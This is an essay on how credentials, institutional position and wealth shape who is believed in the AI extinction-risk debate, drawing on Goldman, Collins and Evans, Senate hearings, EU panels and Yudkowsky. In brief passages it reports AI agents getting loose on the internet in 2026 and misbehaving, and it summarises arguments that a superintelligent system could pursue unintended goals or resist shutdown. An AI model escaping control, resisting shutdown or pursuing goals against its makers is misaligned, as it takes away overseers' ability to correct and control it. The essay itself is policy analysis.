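# Credentials, money and credibility in the debate on AI risk

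## What it means to be taken seriously on AI risk, and who has been

The debate on catastrophic AI risk is about whether advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most mental work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all of it. Warnings about superintelligence go back decades, but heads of government and legislators began to respond seriously only in 2023. People also disagree about whom policymakers should listen to. Some of those who issue the warnings, and some who dismiss them, are professors with major prizes. One of the earliest never went to high school, a few are billionaires, and others run AI companies or have resigned from them.

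Observers disagree even about whether anybody takes the warnings seriously. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that dozens of members of the US Congress called for urgent action that September, after current and former staff of the AI company Anthropic said publicly that AI could end humanity. Two months later the blogger Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, described asking at a technology critic's book talk why extinction-risk activists and data-centre protesters have so little to do with each other. The audience laughed. Both accounts can be right, because "taken seriously" has at least four meanings:

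- Access is a meeting, an invitation to testify or a reply from someone who makes policy. The senior Democrat on one congressional committee told Solender, anonymously, that people who bring "extreme predictions" about AI usually damage their own credibility. Those people had access and did not gain belief.
- Belief means that the policymaker comes to think the claim true, or likely enough to matter. Ted Lieu, a California congressman, put his name to a 2023 statement on extinction risk and is now pushing a bill that would make developers build a "kill switch" into AI systems.
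- Appointment is a formal advisory role. After the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, the British government chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair an international scientific report on AI safety.
- Influence is a change in a policy decision that would not have happened without the speaker. Clean examples on AI are scarce. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), one researcher's resignation letter brought three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same bill, which is close, but a bill with three backers is not yet a decision.

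Influence is by far the hardest of the four to establish, since it depends on what would have happened otherwise. It also does not necessarily follow from the other three. In the September 2026 episode, dozens of members were convinced, but they had not persuaded the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, who controls the calendar. He planned a vote on a narrow data-centre bill and, as Solender reported, gave no sign of wanting broader AI regulation.

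A speaker's standing can come from credentials, an institutional position or wealth. A credential is formal recognition of competence, such as the Turing Award (computing's highest prize) that Geoffrey Hinton shared for his work on neural networks. An institutional position gives a speaker standing regardless of their degrees. When Evan Hubinger wrote in 2026 that AI could kill all humans, reporters quoted him because he leads alignment work at Anthropic. Wealth can do the same. Elon Musk, who has no degree in AI, made headlines in 2014 by comparing its development to "summoning the demon". In practice the three sources overlap. Demis Hassabis has a doctorate, runs Google DeepMind and is rich, and no one can tell from his case alone which of these leads people to take him seriously. Wealth can also help someone gain an institutional position. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped to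 found a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge in 2012.

### The claim, and why a lawmaker cannot check it unaided

Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the argument for the extinction claim in *The Problem*, written on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They argue that AI progress will not stop at the human level, because computers that learn a task at all have usually gone on to do it far better than people. A superintelligent system would very likely pursue goals, and with today's methods those goals would very likely not be the ones its makers intended. In their view, a system that had such goals and was more capable than humanity would be lethal, but governments could still prevent this with sufficiently aggressive policy.

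Informed critics dispute each step of the argument. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet, and rejects the comparison to a separate species with a will of its own. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) states its conclusion in its title.

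A legislator who hears both sides has few ways to decide between them. The outcome has never happened, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the warning. The middle steps of the argument concern how training shapes what a system pursues, a technical question on which specialists disagree. Their estimates do not help much either. Hinton has given both a 10% chance of human extinction within twenty years and, in April 2024, a figure above 50%. Hubinger's estimate is above 10% within a decade. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, whom Wennerberg quotes, gave a chance of perhaps 20% that within a year AI would stop people from going about life normally, which includes major wars as well as death. These estimates cover different outcomes and periods, and nobody can derive any of them from data.

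So the lawmaker ends up choosing whom to trust rather than judging the claim itself. The anonymous committee Democrat supported a special committee on AI because it would be "a waste" to have staff learn the subject in depth when such a panel could "do that work for me". Most members of most legislatures are probably in the same position, which is reasonable for people with many other subjects to cover.

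### Who carried the claim, 2000 to 2026

Two eminent mathematicians, Alan Turing and I. J. Good, wrote about machines overtaking humans decades ago, though neither started a campaign about it. Turing wrote in 1951 that machines would probably "take control" at some stage. In 1965 Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine that can design better machines leaves human intelligence far behind.

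Eliezer Yudkowsky left school after the eighth grade and taught himself. By MIRI's account, he founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. He then came to fear what such a system might do, and by 2005 the institute had turned to the risks, which scientists in the field largely ignored. The Atkinses funded it from the start, and the investor Peter Thiel backed the yearly conference it began with Stanford University in 2006. It still had little standing, and in 2011 its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. But the 2009 edition of the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, had already discussed Yudkowsky's proposal for designing a "friendly" AI.

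The claim reached a wide audience in 2014. Russell, a Berkeley professor who had begun to speak about the danger at a conference the year before, published a warning that April with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark. A few months later, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book that drew on Yudkowsky's work. Musk made his remark about the demon in October. In January 2015 Musk, Hawking and dozens of AI researchers signed an open letter, though it was mild and asked mainly for research on making AI safe and beneficial.

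Most AI researchers did not change their minds. Andrew Ng, a leading figure in machine learning, compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Some researchers discounted Russell, despite his textbook, as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that came before machine learning. The field was by then turning to deep learning, a kind of machine learning that uses large neural networks. The most prominent deep-learning scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, played down the danger. A credential evidently counts for less when the audience thinks it is out of date or from the wrong subfield.

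Hinton and Bengio both changed their position in public in 2023. Hinton said he had recently cut his estimate of the time to general-purpose AI from "20 to 50 years" to "20 years or less". On 30 May he and Bengio signed the CAIS statement, which was organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and became the best-known document of the debate. It reads in full: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

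The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence containing no argument, probability or policy. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, had suggested a sentence instead of a letter so that more people could agree to it. In the accompanying text, the organisers said they wanted to make severe risks easier to talk about and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts worried about them, so that each worried expert would know about the others. In a forum announcement, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, they also hoped to move the subject further into the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can raise in politics without seeming extreme.

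All of the statement's force therefore lay in the names, and the organisers presented them accordingly. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) sorted notable signatories by their claim to authority:

- the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic;
- authors of the standard textbooks on AI (Russell and Norvig), deep learning (Bengio and Ian Goodfellow) and reinforcement learning (Andrew Barto);
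- three Turing Award winners, Hinton, Bengio and the cryptographer Martin Hellman, with a note that Hinton and Bengio were the two most cited computer scientists;
- scientists behind famous systems, such as David Silver for the Go program AlphaGo and Ilya Sutskever for OpenAI's GPT models;
- AI professors from Chinese universities, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology.

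The press release also noted that no leaders from Meta had signed. The signature page labels each name "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". Hassabis and Amodei are listed as AI Scientists. Altman, who ran the most famous AI company of the three and has no degree, is listed under Other Notable Figures, along with Bill Gates and Congressman Lieu.

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully" at it. Critics questioned the signatories' motives. The researcher Timnit Gebru objected to warnings from "the same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". She had a point about the executives on the list, who stood to gain if the public thought their products powerful, but her complaint applies less to the professors who signed.

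Yudkowsky returned to prominence in the debate in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller he wrote with MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and which a congressman later held up in the House. A year after the book came out, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic to warn the public, and several of his former colleagues supported him under their own names.

### Outsiders first, professors later

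People without credentials built the campaign, and wide attention came after people with credentials joined it. One can read this history as a vindication of the outsiders, who saw the problem about eighteen years before Hinton said so in public, or equally as proof that being early achieved little until a Turing Award winner agreed.

Campaigners tend to say they are taken seriously because eminent scientists share their concerns. One writes in *Today might be my last birthday* that the scientists' statement and Hinton's Nobel Prize make it much easier to get people to pay attention, and that some people in government will now listen to scientists. Citing people of higher standing who say the same thing is a way of borrowing their authority. Bensinger and colleagues at MIRI do this too when they quote the CAIS statement before beginning their own argument, and then describe Hinton, Bengio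 and Sutskever as the three most cited living scientists in AI. Credentials can also sway sympathisers when they decide whom to fund. Astral Codex Ten's blogger, who had made grants in the field, recalls in *Book Review* asking MIRI why it deserved money more than a group with an "army of bright-eyed Harvard grads" or one with Hinton as its spokesperson, to which MIRI answered "moral clarity".

A rival explanation is that the professors' reputations had little effect, and people paid attention because AI itself had become impressive by 2023. Anyone could hold a conversation with a language model, and a warning that had sounded like science fiction in 2005 now referred to something on the listener's own phone. If so, progress in AI both changed the professors' minds and drew the public's attention, and neither change need have caused the other. Hinton's case fits this well, because he attributed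 his change of mind to the progress of the technology.

The years 2014 and 2015 offer a rough test, because prominent people were already warning about AI but powerful systems did not yet exist. Hawking was about as famous as a scientist can be, Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook and Musk was rich. They got headlines and some research funding, but most of the AI field carried on as before, which counts in favour of the rival explanation. So does one forum member's account in *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*. The writer found Yudkowsky's case intellectually convincing in 2022, but it didn't feel "that real" and they did little about it. The danger finally felt real to them because of "the swarm", apparently the OpenAI agents that got loose on the internet in mid-2026. This is only one person's account, but Hinton, Bengio and the other signatories of the CAIS statement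 had spoken up in between, and the writer had still grown less impressed by Yudkowsky's view.

The period after 2023 fits neither explanation well. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* describes how talk of extinction faded as people took up AI for work, for school and for planning their children's birthday parties. The professors had not recanted, and the systems kept improving. Perhaps people grew less afraid as AI became familiar, until agents began to misbehave and insiders began to resign. Both happened within a few months of each other in 2026, so the two causes are again hard to separate.

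The progress of AI probably explains most of the timing, including why the professors changed their positions when they did. It explains much less about whom policymakers turned to once they were alarmed. In 2023 the British government could have called on those who had studied the danger longest, but it went to Bengio, who had spent years playing it down.

There are three views about how policymakers choose whom to listen to, or how they should. The first is that policymakers need credentials as a filter, because people who cannot check a claim have to rely on people whose competence other experts have checked. The second is that policymakers should weigh a speaker's arguments and how well their past claims have held up, since a title shows what a field thought of someone, not whether that person is right about AI. The third is that money determines whom policymakers hear, because it pays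 for the institutes, staff and introductions that give a speaker access to them. The first two views are mainly about what policymakers should do and the third about what happens, so a person could consistently hold more than one.

The two views still disagree about facts. If credentials work as a filter, credentialed experts should have been more accurate about AI than everyone else. The larger their advantage, the weaker the case for relying on arguments and track records instead. Defenders of either view need to know whether audiences judge the same claim differently when a different name is attached to it, and whether campaigners without credentials who gain access are ever believed or have any influence. Company insiders are harder to classify, because people may listen to them for what they know, where they worked or the pay they gave up. If money decides the outcome, the better-funded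 side should have won earlier disputes over dangerous technology even when the most eminent scientists opposed that side.

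## The case for relying on credentials, and how official bodies apply it

Someone can defend relying on credentials without believing that professors are right about AI, as long as the policymaker cannot check the claims herself and lacks the time to hear everyone who wants to advise her. A doctorate or a professorship shows that people able to test the holder's competence once did so, and she can confirm it in a minute. She also has to justify her choice of adviser to others. In *Expertise and public policy*, a guide for the Australian Parliament, Thomas and Buckmaster point out that policymakers look to experts for legitimacy as well as knowledge, and that people now question expert claims more than ever. A senator who votes to restrict a large industry will find it easier to defend her vote by citing a Turing Award winner's warning than a self-taught writer's essay.

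### Five kinds of evidence for a novice

Philosophers have studied her problem in a general form. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagined a novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other. She has no opinions on the subject that she trusts enough to judge between them, and no time to become an expert before she must decide. An earlier philosopher, John Hardwig, had called a layperson's reliance on experts necessarily blind. Goldman thought novices could do somewhat better, and listed five kinds of evidence they might use:

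- the arguments that the rivals give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people qualified to judge the rivals' expertise, including formal credentials
- the rivals' interests and biases
- their track records

Experts' arguments give a novice limited help, because much of what an expert asserts is "esoteric", Goldman's term for claims whose truth the novice cannot judge. Few legislators, for example, can tell whether today's training methods produce an honest AI system or one that merely looks honest. A legislator can still watch the debate. If one side answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, she has some reason to think the first side knows more, even though she cannot assess the answers. Goldman warns, however, that quick, polished answers can come from coaching as well as from knowledge. Committee hearings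 provide some of this evidence, but witnesses mostly answer members' questions and seldom have to answer each other.

Counting heads is easier, but Goldman distrusts it unless the experts reached their views at least partly independently. His argument uses Bayes' rule, under which evidence should shift a belief according to how much likelier the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. Suppose an expert would endorse the extinction claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. Her endorsement doubles the odds, so a novice who started at 10% should move to about 18%. An equally reliable expert who judges independently doubles the odds again, to about 31%. Write X and Y for the two endorsements and H for the claim. The factor by which the odds should change is then

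P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H).

If Y would be equally likely to follow X whether H was true or false, the fraction on the right equals 1, and the novice should stay at 18%, however many such followers there are. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replied that this principle does not hold in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption, which would leave more room for judging by the number of experts on each side.

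The signatures on the CAIS statement are stronger evidence if the signatories reached their views independently. Hinton has said that the progress of the technology changed his mind, so he reached the conclusion on his own. A professor who signed mainly because Hinton had signed would add much less. A legislator cannot tell from the list of names which signatories formed their own view and which followed others.

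Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement among experts. Established authorities certify trainees once satisfied that they have mastered what the authorities consider the discipline's fundamental methods and know what they consider its basic facts. A credential is therefore only as reliable as the people who grant it. Goldman's example of certifiers who may not deserve trust is the mental health profession, where the psychologist Robyn Dawes found practitioners' expertise very doubtful despite their many qualifications. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that the holder can build and analyse learning systems, but no examiners have tested candidates on what a superintelligent system would do, because there are no established facts to test them on.

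An expert's interests are often among the easiest things for a novice to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A legislator can easily learn that a witness works for OpenAI. The likely bias is less obvious than it is with drugs, because an executive might gain by exaggerating AI's power or by playing down its dangers. AI safety nonprofits have interests too, because their donors give money on the understanding that the danger is real. Goldman thought a bias that affected a whole field would be especially hard for a novice to detect.

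Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because a claim that only experts can assess today may be one that anybody can check later. Few people in 2000 could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. Someone who repeatedly gets such questions right must have knowledge that the rest of us lack. But novices seldom know the records of the experts they are judging. The extinction claim is especially hard to test this way, since nobody would be left to check it if it came true. Smaller predictions about AI can eventually be checked, but somebody has to collect them.

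The best argument for credentials also rests on track records. Goldman accepts that if some people have proved their expertise and go on to train others, a novice can reasonably infer that the trainees know similar things. On this account, a doctorate is evidence of expertise because the people who trained its holder have a track record. Deep learning does well by that standard, because the methods of Hinton, Bengio and their students produced systems that anyone can try. A legislator therefore has good reason to think that people from this school know how to make neural networks work, but she cannot infer from this whether they know how to control a system cleverer than its makers.

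A busy legislator can check experts' credentials and interests within minutes. She can also count how many experts hold each view, though she won't know how many of them reached it independently. Assessing their arguments and track records would take her staff weeks, so defenders of credentials can fairly say that weak evidence is more useful to her than stronger evidence she will never collect. But she still has to decide which credentials are relevant, which takes a little of the expertise she lacks.

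### What someone who has never trained a model can know

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans start from the fact that politics moves faster than scientific consensus, so policymakers have to decide who the experts are before scientists agree. Collins and Evans wanted a principled way to recognise expertise in some people without qualifications while still excluding others.

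They distinguish two levels of expertise. People with contributory expertise know enough to add to a field's work. People with interactional expertise can discuss that work with those who do it but cannot do it themselves. A reviewer in American Scientist described this second group as able to "talk the talk" but not "walk the walk".

Collins and Evans's main example of uncertified contributory expertise is sheep farmers in Cumbria, in the north of England. Radioactive fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills where their sheep grazed. The farmers knew how their sheep behaved and how rainwater ran on the hills, and they had decades of experience of farming near a nuclear plant. Collins and Evans judge that the farmers knew more than the government's scientists in some respects, but the scientists were reluctant to take their advice. They therefore count the farmers as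 experts rather than as laypeople with a right to be heard.

Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, make the stronger argument about interactional expertise that immersion in practitioners' talk, without any practice, can give someone as good an understanding as a practitioner's for making technical judgements. Collins had spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves, and in 2000 he argued heatedly with Barry Barish, the director of the detector project LIGO, over whether the team understood noise in the instruments well enough to build the full-size machines. The two sociologists conjecture that no test using language alone could tell a fully immersed outsider from a practitioner. They did not really believe this conjecture, and were surprised when tests with blind people failed to show where it broke down. They also suspect that the understanding decays unless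 the person keeps talking to practitioners.

A person who has never trained a model has no contributory expertise in training models. Reading widely does not give them interactional expertise, which takes long immersion in researchers' conversation. A self-taught writer who has argued with AI researchers for twenty years may well have it. One who learned the field in 2010 and then stopped talking to the people building neural networks may have expertise only in the AI of 2010. Like the farmers, someone could also have contributory expertise in a neighbouring subject that the people building AI neglect, such as the theory of how agents pursue goals or the safety of nuclear plants.

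The obvious danger is that everyone will claim to be an interactional expert. Collins and Evans themselves object to people using the term to justify joining technical debates without first showing that they have the expertise. *On interactional expertise* argues that the category already puts activists, journalists and sociologists on the same level. There is no certificate for interactional expertise, so a legislator would have to ask practitioners whether talking to a particular campaigner is like talking to a colleague. This is Goldman's appraisal by qualified judges, with no degree involved. It is probably a better test than a CV for this purpose, but hardly any legislator has time to carry it out.

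Collins and Evans also deny authority to some people with excellent credentials. They hold that scientists have no special standing on technical questions outside their own specialism. By that rule, Hawking's opinion on AI deserved no more weight than that of any other well-informed person. The same goes for the professors of climate change and pandemics who signed the CAIS statement, at least on whether AI is likely to escape human control. Collins and Evans make an exception for managers of large technical projects who once did research in a related field, and so know what contributing to a science involves. Hassabis would qualify for this exception.

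### Gaining standing before making strange claims

Some people who worry about AI risk hold a strategic version of the credentials view. They reason that strange claims make audiences less receptive, and that audiences will forgive more strangeness from a professor than from an unknown. They therefore advise campaigners to get a doctorate, a university post or a list of publications before saying in public that AI might kill everyone. The advice depends on whether policymakers use credentials as a filter, even an unfair or inaccurate one, and on whether a famous name changes how people judge a claim, which experiments can test.

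The closest precedent in Collins and Evans comes from medicine. AIDS treatment activists in the United States wanted a say in how researchers ran clinical trials, and found that they had to learn the language of science to represent their community. This fluency, which is interactional expertise, got them into the discussion, and a person can acquire it without enrolling in a program. Their case is stronger evidence for learning the subject first than for getting the degree first.

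Collins and Evans suggest that the Cumbrian farmers might have done better with a go-between, such as a Greenpeace scientist, who could put their points in terms the official scientists would accept. The organisers of the CAIS statement did something similar by asking people of high standing to sign one sentence, which took far less time than establishing their own authority would have.

One serious objection to the strategy is the time it takes. A doctorate and the first years of an academic career can easily take a decade, a long time for anyone who expects superintelligence within two decades. A less obvious problem follows from Goldman's account of credentials, in which students earn them by mastering the methods, and accepting the facts, that the certifiers think fundamental. When leading figures in the field dismissed the danger, a student who shared Yudkowsky's fears would have had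 good reason to keep quiet about them. Some who planned to gain standing before speaking out would presumably have lost the belief along the way, or the habit of stating it plainly.

Founding new academic institutions avoids part of this problem. The Cambridge centre that Tallinn helped to start employs people to study existential risk openly. But sceptics can give its academic posts less weight on the grounds that the people who fund and run such a centre already think the subject is important. Researchers with high standing may also fail to convince their colleagues. When Russell gave his warnings in 2014, much of his own field did not take them seriously.

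### Whom the Senate heard

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six hearings on AI oversight that a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. They ran to 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach's appendix labels each witness by affiliation, and sorting the labels so that each person appears once gives these totals:

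| Background | Witnesses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technology company only | 8 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Brad Smith (Microsoft) |
| Academia and technology industry | 3 | Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus, Helen Toner |
| Former company staff or industry ethics researcher | 2 | William Saunders, Margaret Mitchell |
| Academia without an industry label | 4 | Stuart Russell, Woodrow Hartzog |
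| News media and broadcasting | 3 | Roger Lynch (Condé Nast) |
| State government | 1 | David Scanlan (New Hampshire) |

Thirteen of the 21 witnesses worked or had worked in the technology industry and seven were academics, with three people in both groups. In Leach's text, ten of sixteen participants are from industry, which does not match the appendix. Apart from the media executives, who came to discuss journalism, every witness had a current or past job that explained the invitation. Nobody who testified about AI risk was an outsider, meaning someone with neither a relevant advanced degree nor a position at a university, an AI company or a government.

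Institutional position seems to have mattered more than academic credentials. Altman, who has no degree, appeared at the opening hearing alongside an emeritus professor and an IBM executive. The count alone does not explain why the senators chose company people. They may have wanted technical knowledge, or a chance to question people who could change what companies do.

The second hearing is a small test of how much influence credentials give a speaker. The witnesses, Amodei, Bengio and Russell, had all signed the CAIS statement. Bengio and Russell had also signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, accepted that superhuman AI might be only "a couple of years away", but said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." The two professors had access to him, and he apparently believed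 much of what they said, but they had no influence on the question of a pause.

Leach also records Russell's estimate that artificial general intelligence would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, which Leach calculates is 222 times the value of the US stock market. Russell did not explain the figure in the hearing. Leach, a critic of the AI industry, argues that senators repeated witnesses' hopeful claims and dropped the qualifications. Altman said that AI might one day help to cure cancer but could not do so yet, and Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". These examples suggest that a witness's reputation can help weak claims into the record as well as sound ones.

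### Entry rules for official panels

The European Union has written rules for choosing its scientific advisers on AI. Under its AI Act, a panel of independent experts warns the EU's AI Office about systemic risks from general-purpose models and advises on how to classify and evaluate those models. *Article 3 Selection criteria and composition of the scientific panel* (European Commission, 2025) caps the panel at 60 members, and the Commission chose to fill every place (European Commission, 2025).

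Applicants needed "a PhD or equivalent experience", according to the European Commission. They also needed proven scientific impact on AI research or on the study of AI's effects, according to the MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority. Outsiders would probably find this second requirement harder to meet. A self-taught researcher whose papers other scientists use could meet it, but a campaigner known for speeches and a popular book would struggle. At least four-fifths of the members had to be nationals of EU countries or of certain neighbouring states. The European Commission has since recruited all 60 members.

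Members of the European panel must not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one from their application to the end of their term. Altman and Amodei could therefore testify to the Senate but could not sit on the panel. It makes sense to treat testimony and appointment differently, because senators can question an executive and allow for his interests, which is harder for a regulator who takes his advice in confidence.

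The International AI Safety Report, which the British government chose Bengio to lead, relies on nomination instead. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, describes a group of 96 experts that includes an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN. Each government decides what counts as expertise, so in principle experience can replace a doctorate here too. The writers may also cite work that has not been peer-reviewed, and they judge each source by its originality, its impact and how openly it discusses its methods and limitations. An outsider may therefore find it easier to be cited in the report than to join the group that produces it.

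The United Nations has set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). According to Bommasani, governments and organisations nominate experts to the IPCC and submit material such as a CV and a list of relevant publications. A bureau of experts then picks authors for their knowledge of the topic and for a balance of regions, sexes, institutions and disciplines. Bommasani mentions no required degree, but a publication record serves much the same purpose, since it also shows that other experts have approved a person's work.

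### Years of work instead of a degree

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a looser standard. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries and did not require a degree. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant role, for example at an AI laboratory, safety organisation, think tank or government AI agency. They could also qualify with three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk, including widely circulated papers without peer review. Yudkowsky, who has no degree, would almost certainly have qualified through his two decades at MIRI. A job at an AI company, which disqualifies people from the EU panel, could have helped an applicant qualify.

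Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Anonymity is meant partly to stop people deferring to status. Participants needed credentials of a broad kind to join the study, but after that nobody could tell whether an argument came from a professor or a think-tank analyst. Legislators could copy this arrangement, though few would like taking anonymous advice.

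The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. "Catastrophe" included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. Their average estimate for AI systems with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%.

How much weight these figures deserve depends on who answered. Some participants volunteered through a public form, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may worry more than other experts do. Participants also rated only the risks they knew best. A more basic problem is that few people spend years working on AI risk unless they already think it is serious, so choosing people for their experience of the subject partly selects for those who hold that view. A stricter rule would not solve this, because a panel of professors who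 have spent their careers building AI would have its own bias, probably in the other direction.

### Whether AI researchers should speak as a body

Bommasani, of Stanford University, wants the people who build AI to take on a larger role. He argues that policymakers can already obtain research on AI and that the International AI Safety Report summarizes it well, but that no body exists to establish what AI scientists agree on. In his view, NeurIPS, the leading annual AI research conference, could do that because researchers from the whole field already go there and its reputation would carry weight with governments. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024.

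He proposes some cheap trials. A standing working group would meet throughout the year. The conference would invite papers aimed at finding agreement and hold debates on disputed questions, with surveys of researchers before and after. His sample topics are fairly narrow. They include which tests of AI models are reliable enough for use in law, and how to set the thresholds that decide which models a law covers, such as the 10^26 computing operations in a Biden administration executive order.

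Some in the field object that policy is not NeurIPS's business, but Bommasani replies that researchers already submit papers on it. Others think AI scientists disagree too much to reach a consensus. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before years of work through the IPCC brought them together. He concedes that NeurIPS depends heavily on the AI industry for money and that many of its leaders and attendees come from industry, but he believes conflict-of-interest rules can manage this.

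He also concedes a criticism of the IPCC that matters more for catastrophic risk, which is that seeking consensus favours the expected outcomes, on which scientists can agree, and plays down the extreme ones. AI experts also disagree most about extreme risks. A NeurIPS consensus might therefore be least useful on catastrophic risk, which legislators find hardest to assess.

There is also reason to doubt that people who build AI are experts in its risks. If authority stops at the edge of a specialism, as Collins and Evans maintain, a researcher who makes image generators more efficient has contributory expertise in image generators. Whether a future system would resist being switched off is a different subject, and surveys can measure how much AI researchers know about it. Bommasani's supporters could answer that nobody can judge a technology's risks without knowing how it works, and that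 builders know this best. They would be right about his sample topics, since designing a good test of a model is close to the daily work of many NeurIPS researchers. The reply is much weaker on the probability of extinction, because experience of building today's systems is relevant to only part of the argument.

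## The case for judging arguments and track records instead

Most people who would rather judge arguments than credentials accept that a credential is evidence, but they regard it as second-hand. Experts believe things for reasons, so an expert's belief suggests that good reasons for it probably exist. Someone who already knows those reasons doesn't need to rely on that inference.

### What an endorsement adds

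In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a listener named Arthur. A famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old boy with a long arrest record each tell him something surprising about rocks, without giving reasons. Arthur thinks the geologist's statement is 90% likely to be true and the boy's 10%. Two other speakers tell him surprising things about physics. One gives a detailed argument with references, and the other makes several leaps of faith. Arthur again gives the first speaker's statement 90% and the second's 10%.

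Authority and argument look equally useful until Arthur asks for the information he is missing in each case. The geologist and the boy then give equally good, full technical cases, and their references check out. The two physics speakers turn out to have the same credentials. Yudkowsky thinks the geologist should now have at best a minor advantage over the boy, while the better physics argument should keep a large one.

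He explained the difference with causal diagrams, using the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In his example a sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and the pavement is slippery 90% of the time that it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night makes the pavement slippery only by way of the sprinkler. Knowing about the sprinkler "screens off" the night. Yudkowsky drew a similar chain from the truth of a claim to the quality of the arguments for it, and from there to what experts believe. If the chain is right, then

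P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument).

In other words, a listener who has fully assessed an argument learns nothing more about the claim from finding out who endorses it.

Suppose a legislator gives some claim about AI a 10% chance before she hears from anyone. The argument for it has two halves. Each half would survive a careful check with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, independently of the other. An expert reads both halves without error and endorses the claim only if both survive. The expert would therefore endorse a true claim with probability 0.64 and a false one with probability 0.16, so an endorsement multiplies the odds by 4. Its value to the legislator depends on how much of the argument she has already checked and found sound:

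| Share of the argument checked | Her estimate before the endorsement | Factor the endorsement adds | Her estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 4 | 31% |
| Half | 18% | 2 | 31% |
| All | 31% | 1 | 31% |

She ends at 31% each time because this expert never makes a mistake. Real experts sometimes misread an argument, so someone who had competently checked all of it would know more than someone who had only heard the endorsement.

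The bottom row holds only if the truth affects the expert's opinion solely through the argument. Suppose the expert has also read the surrounding literature, and would have found a serious rebuttal there 10% of the time if the claim were true and 40% of the time if it were false. The endorsement then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by a further 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so a legislator who had checked every line of the argument should still move from 31% to 40%. Yudkowsky concedes that good authorities are more likely to know about counterevidence, and writes that "in practice you can never completely eliminate reliance on authority." He would trust E. T. Jaynes, a leading writer on probability theory, slightly more than himself on the same statement about probability. He adds that a stronger argument easily outweighs that slight advantage, and that he once found a small error in one of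 Jaynes's books.

The bottom row also applies only if she can check the argument. Consider a legislator who believes she has checked all of it but could follow only the first half. Both halves looked fine to her, so her estimate is 31%. The expert then declines to endorse the claim. If she thinks the argument has screened off the expert's opinion, she will ignore the refusal. But in the example the expert refuses only when one of the halves fails, and since the first half is sound, the second must have failed. Her estimate should be about 7%. The principle misleads her most when she is wrong about what she can follow, and she may not notice that mistake as she reads.

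Yudkowsky did state this condition. Arthur has to understand the technical arguments, "otherwise they're just impressive noises". The speaker also has to set out every step and all the support behind the belief. Experts rarely do that even for colleagues, and in an afternoon a witness can usually tell a committee only a small part of what convinced them.

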